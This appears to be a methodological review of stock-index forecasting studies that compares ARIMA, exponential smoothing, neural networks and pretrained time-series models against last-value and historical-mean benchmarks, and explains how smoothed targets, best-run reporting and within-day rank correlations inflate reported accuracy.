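A study can include a random walk and still lack a valid benchmark. Uzzal and Ślepaczuk (2023), in *The performance of time series forecasting*, compared an ARIMA(1,1,1) model with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries information forward from earlier time steps. They forecast the S&P 500 one day ahead for 1,005 days, from July 2016 to June 2020:

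| Model | RMSE (points) | MAE (points) | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Random walk" | 1,066.57 | 958.36 | 34.42% |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) | 27.23 | 16.96 | 0.13% |
| LSTM | 37.40 | 21.77 | 0.81% |

ARIMA appears to beat the random walk by a factor of 39 in Uzzal and Ślepaczuk's comparison, most likely because the benchmark is a simulated path that wandered away from the index. A one-day last-value forecast cannot miss the S&P 500 by a third of its level on average. Even repeating the index level from the start of the test, about 2,100, for all four years would have missed by only about 600 points on average. Uzzal and Ślepaczuk correctly define the random walk forecast as the last observed value, but they caption their chart of it "simulation" and repeat the same error figures beside ARIMA results from other test periods.

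We roughly estimate from the S&P 500's closing levels that the missing benchmark, the last-value forecast, has an RMSE of about 33 points over these days, which include several moves of more than 200 points in March 2020. The LSTM would then be less accurate than the last-value forecast. ARIMA's RMSE would be about 18% lower than the benchmark's, but that would require ARIMA to predict about a third of the variance of daily changes, which is very hard to believe. ARIMA's reported MAPE of 0.13% also needs checking. The LSTM's MAE and MAPE together imply an average index level of about 2,700, and at that level ARIMA's MAE of 16.96 points would be 0.63%.

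Uzzal and Ślepaczuk also show how much the test period affects an error measured in index points. The same ARIMA(1,1,1) specification had an RMSE of 19.80 over the 3,395 days from the start of 2007 and 51.96 over the last 62 days, in the spring of 2020. The LSTM's RMSE ranged from 37 to 77 points when only the number of passes through the training data changed. A comparison of ARIMA with an LSTM therefore depends partly on how well the researcher set up the network.

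Huang's study contains the opposite problem, a last-value forecast under another name. One of its methods, the "enhanced multi-day" framework, takes the change in the index over the past i days and subtracts it from the current level:

forecast = P(t) − (P(t) − P(t−i)) = P(t−i)

The current level cancels out, leaving the level i days earlier, which Huang compares with the level on day t. The method is therefore exactly the last-value forecast at a horizon of i days. Its MAPE is 0.89% at one day and 1.93% at five days, close to the √5 growth expected for a random walk. Huang credits the method with strong short-term accuracy.

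We can judge Huang's other two methods against this accidental benchmark. The first, a Gaussian process, is a flexible regression that also estimates its own uncertainty. Its lowest RMSE was 46.88 points, against 48.72 for the last-value forecast. But the published algorithm makes its predictions on the same data it used for fitting, so some improvement is guaranteed. Huang also describes the errors as remarkably consistent across forecast horizons from one to 20 days. In the algorithm, though, those numbers are how many past closes the model receives as inputs. The forecast is always for the next day, so there is no reason for the error to grow.

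Huang ranks the other method, an ensemble that combines the Gaussian process with decision trees, as the best, with an RMSE of 36.80. This is 24% below the last-value RMSE, but the two tests cover different periods. The reported R² values imply that index levels had a standard deviation of about 770 points in the last-value test and about 250 in the ensemble test. Huang's chart of the ensemble covers July 2022 to January 2024, while the last-value chart covers 2020 to 2025. Without a last-value error for the shorter period, readers can't tell how much of the 24% difference reflects forecasting skill.

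The same table includes the smoothing result of 54.85 and an ARIMA model with an RMSE of 614, both from other studies. Neither number is comparable with Huang's results. An error of 614 points is more than ten times a typical daily move in the index, so it can hardly come from a one-day forecast.

Some studies report that ARIMA beat a naive forecast. Funde and Damani describe a 2013 study in which Ivanovic, Bogdan and Baresa tried 200 ARIMA models on weekly closes of Croatia's CROBEX index and chose ARIMA(16,1,16), which outperformed the naive model. That model has 32 coefficients, and the data ran from 2011 to 2013, at most about 156 weeks. If there were no pattern for the coefficients to capture, estimating them would add about 20% to the squared error on new data. A win for such a model is more likely to come from the search over 200 candidates than from a pattern that depends on the past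 16 weeks.

### A test with the right benchmark

Sitaula and Opitz used the last-value forecast as the main benchmark in their study of the S&P 500. Their data ran from January 2006 to July 2025, and they kept the last 966 trading days, from September 2021 onwards, for testing. Each model forecast the next day's closing level from nine inputs: the current close, market volatility, the dollar's exchange rate, interest rates, unemployment, consumer sentiment and three technical indicators calculated from past prices.

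The models were five kinds of linear regression and two kinds of neural network, the LSTM and the simpler recurrent neural network (RNN). Results for neural networks depend on their random starting values. Sitaula and Opitz therefore trained each of 24 network designs 30 times, 720 runs in all, and reported the average. The best results in each family were:

| Model | RMSE (points) | MAPE | Squared error relative to the last value |
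|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 53.16 | 0.817% | – |
| RNN, three layers | 53.97 | 0.837% | +3.1% |
| LSTM, one layer | 54.06 | 0.843% | +3.4% |
| LSTM, two layers | 54.41 | 0.847% | +4.8% |
| Linear regression (Lasso) | 54.63 | 0.864% | +5.6% |
| RNN, one layer | 56.27 | 0.881% | +12.0% |

No model had a lower average RMSE than the last-value forecast, at 53.16. The five linear regressions ranged from 54.63 to 55.19. The paper gives the three-layer RNN's average as 53.97 in its table and 54.62 in its text, but both are higher than the last-value forecast's.

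If the index was unpredictable over these days, the excess error of Lasso, a regression that drops weak inputs, implies that its forecasts were typically about 13 points from the last value. Sitaula and Opitz attribute the excess partly to the noise from fitting eight extra coefficients, but with 3,840 days of training data, that noise should add only about 0.2% to the squared error. A likelier cause is that they fitted each model once, on index levels up to about 4,500, and then used it to forecast levels above 6,000.

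They also tested whether the networks were significantly worse than the last-value forecast. To reduce the effect of random starting values, they averaged the forecasts of ten LSTMs and those of ten three-layer RNNs. The LSTM average had an RMSE of 53.90, and the RNN average had an RMSE of 53.71. The Diebold–Mariano test, corrected for small samples, gave p-values of 0.178 and 0.250, so neither difference was significant.

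The paper first says that the test lacks the power to show a difference, and then that the networks add no forecasting value at a level the test could detect. A confidence interval is more informative. For the LSTM average, the mean loss differential is 79.5 squared points and the test statistic is 1.35, so the standard error is about 59. The 95% interval for its squared error runs from 1.3% below to 6.9% above that of the last-value forecast. This rules out a large improvement, but not an R² of 0.5%, which could still be valuable to an investor.

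### How an error of 55 becomes one of 34

Sitaula and Opitz also explain why earlier papers report much lower errors for similar networks. Some researchers score their forecasts against an index smoothed with wavelets, a technique for removing noise. This can lower the RMSE by 10 to 20 points. Others train the same network many times and report the lowest error, which Sitaula and Opitz estimate lowers it by another 1 to 3 points. When a study also leaves out the last-value forecast, readers have no benchmark for detecting the problem.

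Sitaula and Opitz say these practices together can turn a properly measured average RMSE of about 55 into a reported figure of about 34, which would look like a 30% to 40% improvement over the last-value forecast. The arithmetic works if smoothing the target removes about 20 points, the top of their range, and picking the best run removes one more. They give no table of results for smoothed targets, so 34 is an estimate, not an experimental result.

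The study's runs show the effect of picking the best result. Among 180 runs of the one-layer RNN, the lowest RMSE was 52.99, just below the 53.16 from using the last value as the forecast, but on average the same networks were among the worst in the study. A paper that reported only the best run could have claimed that a simple neural network beat the random walk.

Claims of much larger gains remain common. Uzzal and Ślepaczuk cite a 2018 study by Siami-Namini and colleagues in which LSTMs had errors 84% to 87% lower than those of ARIMA. If that figure refers to RMSE and ARIMA did about as well as using the last value as the forecast, the LSTMs would have predicted about 98% of the variance of price changes. They also cite a combined ARIMA and LSTM model with an RMSE of 1.74 points on the S&P 500, a small fraction of a normal day's move. Errors this small point to a leak of future data or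 a smoothed target. In Uzzal and Ślepaczuk's own results, ARIMA outperformed the LSTM.

Barlybayev, Ongalov and colleagues (2025) compared a wider set of models on S&P 500 data from May 2020 to May 2025. Their classical models included ARIMA, exponential smoothing and the Holt–Winters method, which adds a seasonal pattern to Holt's method. They also tested several kinds of machine learning and found that a neuro-fuzzy system, which combines a neural network with if-then rules, was the most accurate. Their abstract does not list a last-value forecast among the models, so it is unclear whether the neuro-fuzzy system would have beaten one.

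Sitaula and Opitz did not test ARIMA or exponential smoothing, but their result gives a sense of how hard it is to beat a last-value forecast over nearly four years of daily data, even for models with access to much more than past prices. It also shows why a ranking that omits that forecast can mislead. Their LSTM beat their linear regressions, so a comparison of only those models would have favored the LSTM.

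### Daily series in the M4 competition

The M4 competition, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis organized in 2018, tested forecasting methods on 100,000 time series from several fields, including finance. It is the best-known large test in which both ARIMA and exponential smoothing were compared with a simple benchmark. According to *M4 competition*, a page by the Makridakis centre (MOFC), which ran the competition, the organizers ranked point forecasts by the overall weighted average (OWA). The OWA divides each of two error measures by the error of a seasonally adjusted last-value forecast and averages the two ratios, so a method with an OWA above 1 is worse than the benchmark. None of the index studies above that compare ARIMA with smoothing uses a measure like this.

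A more recent test on the same data suggests that the last-value benchmark is hardest to beat at daily frequency. temporalcv's *Benchmark Results* (2025), from the developers of an open-source forecasting library, compares nine models on 4,773 of the M4 series. Automatic exponential smoothing won on quarterly, monthly and weekly data, and automatic ARIMA won on hourly data. The last-value forecast won on the 1,000 daily series. These counts of wins do not show how close the other models came. The daily series are also not all stock prices.

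This pattern fits the data, since hourly series often have a daily cycle that ARIMA can learn, while many daily economic series have little repeating structure. *FinTSBridge* (2025), a set of tests for financial forecasting models, shows a similar contrast for longer forecasts. Repeating the last value as the forecast gave large errors on road traffic data, which have a strong daily cycle, but small errors on exchange rates.

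## Published tests on index returns

Studies that forecast returns usually include a simple benchmark, which most comparisons on index levels lack. Some use a forecast of zero return, which is the same as forecasting that the index stays at its last value, and others use the historical mean return. Models that rely on past prices alone have rarely beaten either benchmark by much. The gains that were found came mostly from small companies or from periods of a few years.

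### Autoregression and smoothing against the historical mean

Timmermann (2008), in *Elusive Return Predictability*, tested both kinds of model on monthly US stock returns from January 1970 to December 2005. One target was the return of a portfolio that weights companies by market value, as the S&P 500 does. Another portfolio weighted all companies equally, so small companies dominated it. Timmermann estimated each model twice, once on all data since the end of 1959 and once on the latest ten years.

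The autoregression forecasts next month's return from a constant and past returns, which makes it an ARIMA(p,1,0) model of the log index. The smoothing model applies simple exponential smoothing to the returns instead of the index level. For the log index, this is Holt's method with α fixed at 1. Timmermann's own "Holt" model goes a step further and extrapolates a trend in the returns, which amounts to differencing the log index three times. Timmermann's RMSEs imply these out-of-sample R² values against the historical mean:

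| Model | Value-weighted, all past data | Value-weighted, last ten years | Equal-weighted, all past data | Equal-weighted, last ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | −0.6% | −1.0% | +3.9% | +1.5% |
| Exponential smoothing of returns | −0.9% | −4.8% | −2.6% | −3.9% |
| Holt smoothing of returns | −6.9% | −32.8% | −17.8% | −28.3% |
| Two-layer neural network | −0.6% | −5.0% | +7.5% | −4.6% |
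| Average of nine models | +0.9% | −0.6% | +4.5% | +3.0% |

Neither autoregression nor smoothing beat the historical mean on the value-weighted portfolio. The Bayesian criterion often selected no past returns for the autoregression, leaving only the constant. Autoregression beat smoothing in all four comparisons. Timmermann tested the ten-year versions with a method by Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White, which compares forecasts as people would make them in practice, including estimation error. The p-value for autoregression against smoothing was 0.08 on the value-weighted portfolio and 0.05 on the equal-weighted one. The difference between autoregression and the historical mean was not significant on either portfolio.

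The study does not include simple exponential smoothing of the index level, the version used in most level comparisons. That method has no drift term, so it would be at a disadvantage in monthly data.

The gains on the equal-weighted portfolio are large for return forecasts. Timmermann attributes the autocorrelation behind them to less active trading in small stocks, so part of the gain may come from stale prices, at which nobody can trade. The autoregression's R² rose from 1.9% in the 1970s to 6.3% in the 1980s and 7.7% in the 1990s, but the R² implied by the full-period errors is only about 1% for 2000–2005. That drop is consistent with the fall in index autocorrelation around the turn of the century.

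### Gains that came and went

Timmermann also calculated R² over 36-month moving windows. A model that combined past returns with macroeconomic data beat the historical mean in 1974–1976, after the first oil shock, and again in 1983–1987. The neural network beat it slightly in 1982–1985. No model beat it during the bull market of the late 1990s.

Timmermann gives the same explanation as in the 2002 paper with Granger, that investors tend to remove a pattern by trading on it. Two findings fit this account. Nearly every model in the study could predict whether small or large companies would have higher returns in the 1970s, but none could after researchers published the small-company effect in 1981. In other research, trading rules that looked profitable in a 1992 paper stopped working in later data. Timmermann notes that the rules' earlier success may also have come from searching through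 many rules.

If predictability comes in short spells, a forecaster could try to detect them. Timmermann tested a rule that uses the average of all the models' forecasts only when both that average and at least one model have recently beaten the historical mean. Otherwise it forecasts the historical mean. Of 20 versions of the rule, 14 had a lower RMSE than the historical mean, and the best had an R² of 0.9%, which could matter to an investor. However, averaging the models all the time also had an R² of 0.9% over 1970–2005, so the gain may come from averaging rather than timing.

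The direction tests can be misleading. Timmermann tested whether forecasts correctly predicted when stocks would do better than Treasury bills. The historical mean had a significant Pesaran–Timmermann statistic of 2.04 on the value-weighted portfolio, although it changes very little from month to month. Its forecasts switched from favoring stocks to favoring bills because interest rates rose above the average stock return in the early 1980s. Autoregression had a statistic of 1.64 and smoothing 1.82, so neither improved on the historical mean.

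### More complicated models in seven countries

In *Non-Linear Predictability in Stock and Bond Returns*, Guidolin, Hyde and colleagues (2007) compared 20 models on monthly returns in the G7 countries. They estimated the models on data starting in February 1979 and forecast returns from early 1995 to January 2007, at horizons of one, three and 12 months. Their benchmarks included a random walk with drift, which forecasts the historical mean, and a first-order autoregression. They did not test exponential smoothing.

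No model was the most accurate in every country. For Italian stocks, the simple benchmarks were generally among the best, while for German stocks about a dozen models ranked near the top on at least one measure. In the US and the UK, the best forecasts came from Markov switching models. These assume that the market moves between two hidden states, such as bull and bear markets, and that the relationship between returns and predictors such as the dividend yield, inflation and interest rates differs between the states. For US stocks one month ahead, these models were significantly more accurate than all but one of the others. In the other five countries, most tests showed no significant differences.

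The US and UK results call for some caution. The switching model has two sets of ten coefficients, and the first forecasts relied on only 192 months of data. If each coefficient adds about 1/T to the squared error, where T is the number of months used for estimation, estimation noise alone would raise that error by around 10% at the start of the test and 6% at the end. To beat the historical mean, the model would have to explain more than that share of the variance in monthly returns, and Campbell and Thompson would regard a monthly R² of 10% as implying profits too large to be credible. It is also worth checking whether such a model infers each month's state only from data available at the time.

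Guidolin and colleagues also made up to 7,980 pairwise comparisons, of which about 400 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. At the longer horizons, they counted a negative variance estimate in the Diebold–Mariano test as an automatic rejection, which makes false positives more likely. In the working paper, they call non-linear effects extremely important for forecasting. In the abstract of the published article, *Non-linear predictability in stock and bond returns*, they write only that capturing these effects "may be key."

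Regime models based only on past returns did not improve forecasts in the US. Timmermann's study includes two models that move smoothly between two regimes depending on earlier returns. When the models were fitted to all past data, their squared errors on the value-weighted portfolio were 4.5% and 8.8% higher than those of the historical mean.

### The dispute over predictors other than past prices

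Economists have proposed dozens of other predictors, such as dividend yields, earnings and interest rates. In 2008, the *Review of Financial Studies* published opposing papers on whether they work. One of them, Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal's *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested the best-known predictors of the equity premium, the return on stocks above the riskless rate. Most had forecast worse than the historical mean for about thirty years, and much of their earlier success came from the oil shock of 1973–1975, one of the spells that Timmermann found.

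Campbell and Thompson replied that a sensible investor would not use the regressions unrestricted. In a short sample, the estimated coefficient on a predictor may have a sign that contradicts theory, so that a high dividend yield predicts lower returns. They set such coefficients to zero, along with any negative forecasts of the equity premium. With these restrictions, most of the predictors beat the historical mean, though by small amounts.

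In *The Dog That Did Not Bark*, John Cochrane simulated returns that really are predictable from dividend yields and found that regressions on those yields still often forecast worse than the historical mean, because of estimation error. A poor out-of-sample result is therefore weak evidence that returns are unpredictable, as Clark and West also argue.

Later data supported the skeptics. Goyal, Welch and Athanasse Zafirov extended the study through 2021 and added 29 variables from 26 papers published after the original. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant in the data used to fit them, and half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample. A few performed reasonably well both in and out of sample.

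The dispute has three implications for models that use past prices alone. First, Campbell and Thompson's restriction on coefficients is hard to apply to these models, because theory does not fix the sign of autocorrelation, which has changed over time in major indices. Second, a dividend yield compares the price with something outside the price series. An ARIMA model that differences the index once makes no such comparison, so its forecasts cannot reflect whether stocks are cheap or expensive. Third, valuation ratios tend to forecast better over a year than over a month, whereas an ARIMA forecast of the one-year return is close to the historical mean.

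### Pretrained models

A pretrained time-series model is a large neural network trained once on a huge collection of series from many fields. It can then forecast a series from its recent history without further training. Three recent studies tested such models on financial returns, one of them on index futures.

*Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin, 2026) tests forecasts of the daily returns of Apple, Amazon, Google, JPMorgan and Meta up to 20 business days ahead, made on ten dates between August 2024 and February 2026. Pretrained models had the lowest MAE in eight of ten tasks, but they were only slightly better than a forecast of zero return, and only two results were significant (p = 0.042 for each, uncorrected for multiple tests). A first-order autoregression had a lower MAE than the zero forecast on four shares,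 by between 0.03% and 0.4%, and a slightly higher one on Meta. For Apple, an exponentially weighted average was 0.02% worse than forecasting zero.

The rankings in this study are hard to trust. We can calculate the zero forecast's error from each model's error and its reported gain over the zero forecast, and the result should be the same for every model on the same share. For Apple's log returns, it is 1.01% using one pretrained model's figures and 1.21% using another's, so the tests probably covered different days. The first model ranks best on Apple with an MAE of 1.04%, even though it did worse than the zero forecast, while the autoregression, which beat the zero forecast, ranks lower with an MAE of 1.21%. The study's largest gain, a 23% lower MAE on Google, would require predicting about 40% of the variance of daily returns.

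Upadhyay (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, tested five pretrained models on Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures. The models forecast 5 to 120 minutes ahead from prices, log returns, returns scaled by volatility, or bars based on trading volume. Upadhyay fixed the analysis plan before opening the test data, but the evidence for this is a time-stamped digital fingerprint on the author's own computer rather than an entry in a public registry. None of the 160 combinations of model, input, horizon and market beat the last-value forecast, and the best had a mean absolute error 0.7% higher than that forecast. In a later test period, none of 120 combinations beat it either.

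Much of the excess error came from forecasts that were too large. When Upadhyay rescaled each model's forecasts in hindsight on earlier data, the best combinations had MAEs within about 0.4% of the last-value forecast's. The study could have missed a weak signal. Upadhyay planted artificial patterns in real data, and even a forecaster who knew the pattern rarely passed the test when each minute's direction matched the previous minute's less than about 60% of the time.

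Kronos, a separate model pretrained on financial data, gave a more promising result for daily returns. Its forecasts of the next day's Nasdaq return had a rank correlation of 0.116 with the outcomes over 349 days (p = 0.015). But trading on the forecasts' direction with one small contract earned $4,682 after costs, while betting on a rise every day earned $13,587. Over the next 119 days Upadhyay examined, the correlation was −0.008.

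*Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025) studied daily returns of individual stocks in 94 countries and regions. In US data, a pretrained model called Chronos had an out-of-sample R² of −47% with five days of history and −1.4% with 512. After further training on financial data, it still did worse than CatBoost, a conventional method based on decision trees, whose R² was between −0.25% and −0.03%. Chronos did better when trained from scratch on financial data alone.

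CatBoost's forecasts had a slightly negative R² but still ranked stocks well. A portfolio that bought the stocks with the best forecasts and sold short those with the worst had an annual Sharpe ratio of about 6 before trading costs. With costs of 0.2%, only some strategies in the study's cost tables had a positive Sharpe ratio, and at 0.4% all were negative. This approach doesn't work for forecasting a single index, because it depends on ranking thousands of stocks against one another each day.

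### A rank correlation that is positive on a random walk

A rank correlation measures whether higher forecasts preceded higher returns. It can make forecasts look more skillful than they are when a study ranks forecasts from successive times within each day and then averages the daily correlations. Calculated this way, the rank correlation for Kronos's forecasts of returns 30 minutes ahead was 0.188, but it was −0.032 when Upadhyay ranked the forecasts from all days together. The same forecasts had an MAE 72% higher than the last-value forecast's.

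A small example shows how this happens. Suppose an index starts at 5,000 and then moves up or down by 50 points twice, each time with equal probability. A forecaster makes one forecast before each move, using the rule that the higher the index stands, the lower the forecast of its next move:

| Moves | Index at the two forecasts | Higher forecast | Higher actual move | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
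| Up, up | 5,000 and 5,050 | First | Tie | None |
| Up, down | 5,000 and 5,050 | First | First | +1 |
| Down, up | 5,000 and 4,950 | Second | Second | +1 |
| Down, down | 5,000 and 4,950 | Second | Tie | None |

The rule is never wrong, even though the moves are coin tosses, because it compares the first forecast with a second one that already reflects the first move. The first forecast is the same in all four cases. After a rise, the second forecast is lower, so the first looks high by comparison and the rule correctly indicates a rise.

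Upadhyay derives the general result. The covariance within a day is the average of forecast times outcome, minus the average forecast times the average outcome. The first part averages zero on a random walk. The second does not, because each later forecast contains the earlier moves. With n forecasts a day, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of a move and a later forecast, and each contributes −σ², where σ² is the variance of one move. Dividing by n² and reversing the sign gives

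expected covariance = σ² × (n − 1) / 2n

This is positive for any n above 1. With two forecasts it is σ²/4, or 625 squared points in the example.

The effect is large in real data. A simple rule, which forecasts that the price will move back to its average over the last 400 minutes, scored 0.35 for forecasts 30 minutes ahead and 0.60 for two hours ahead. Upadhyay then gave every one-minute return a random sign, which removes any predictable direction, and the rule still reached about 95% of those scores. Kronos's forecasts had a correlation of 0.86 with the rule's forecasts. Upadhyay adds that the developers of Kronos mainly use a different rank correlation, which averages zero on a random walk.

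The same bias would distort a comparison of ARIMA with exponential smoothing. Smoothing with α below 1 forecasts a partial reversal of the latest move, while ARIMA with a positive θ forecasts a continuation. On a random walk, ranking n forecasts within each period gives smoothing an expected correlation of about +1/n and ARIMA one of about −1/n. For daily forecasts ranked within months of 21 trading days, these are about +0.05 and −0.05. A real correlation of 0.05 would be a valuable signal, so the bias alone could make smoothing appear to have forecasting skill. Upadhyay recommends ranking either all forecasts together or many assets at the same moment, and reporting the score on data with random signs for comparison.

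### A live test

*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that avoided hindsight because teams had to forecast returns before they occurred. Every four weeks from March 2022 to January 2023, teams submitted forecasts for 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds. For each asset, they gave the probabilities that its return over the next four weeks would rank in the lowest fifth of the 100, the next fifth, and so on. They also submitted a portfolio. The forecasting benchmark gave each fifth a probability of 20%, and the investment benchmark held all 100 assets in equal amounts.

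Of the 163 teams that took part from the start, 38 (23.3%) beat the forecasting benchmark and 47 (28.8%) beat the investment benchmark, measured by return relative to risk. Eleven teams (6.7%) beat both, about the number expected if success at the two tasks were unrelated (163 × 0.233 × 0.288). Among the 138 teams whose forecasts were not copies of the benchmark, the correlation between the two scores was 0.04. Three teams beat the forecasting benchmark in all 12 rounds, and none beat the investment benchmark in all 12.

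This weak link partly reflects how the teams behaved. Many did not base their portfolios on their forecasts, and 39 of the 163 teams submitted only once, so the organizers reused the same entry for the whole year. All five winners of the forecasting prizes updated their entries in every round. Even the 38 teams that beat the forecasting benchmark were overconfident, since outcomes to which they gave probabilities above about 30% happened less often than they had forecast.

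Luck could explain the spread in investment results among teams in the M6 competition. Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, tested whether all teams had the same expected return relative to risk and found no evidence against it (p = 0.926). A year of data has little power to detect such differences, because even a portfolio with a very good true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 would be only about one standard error above zero. Staněk also simulated the competition using actual returns and 163 teams that picked their long and short positions at random. On average, the top 1% of these random teams scored at least 29.8, compared with 26.2 in the real competition.
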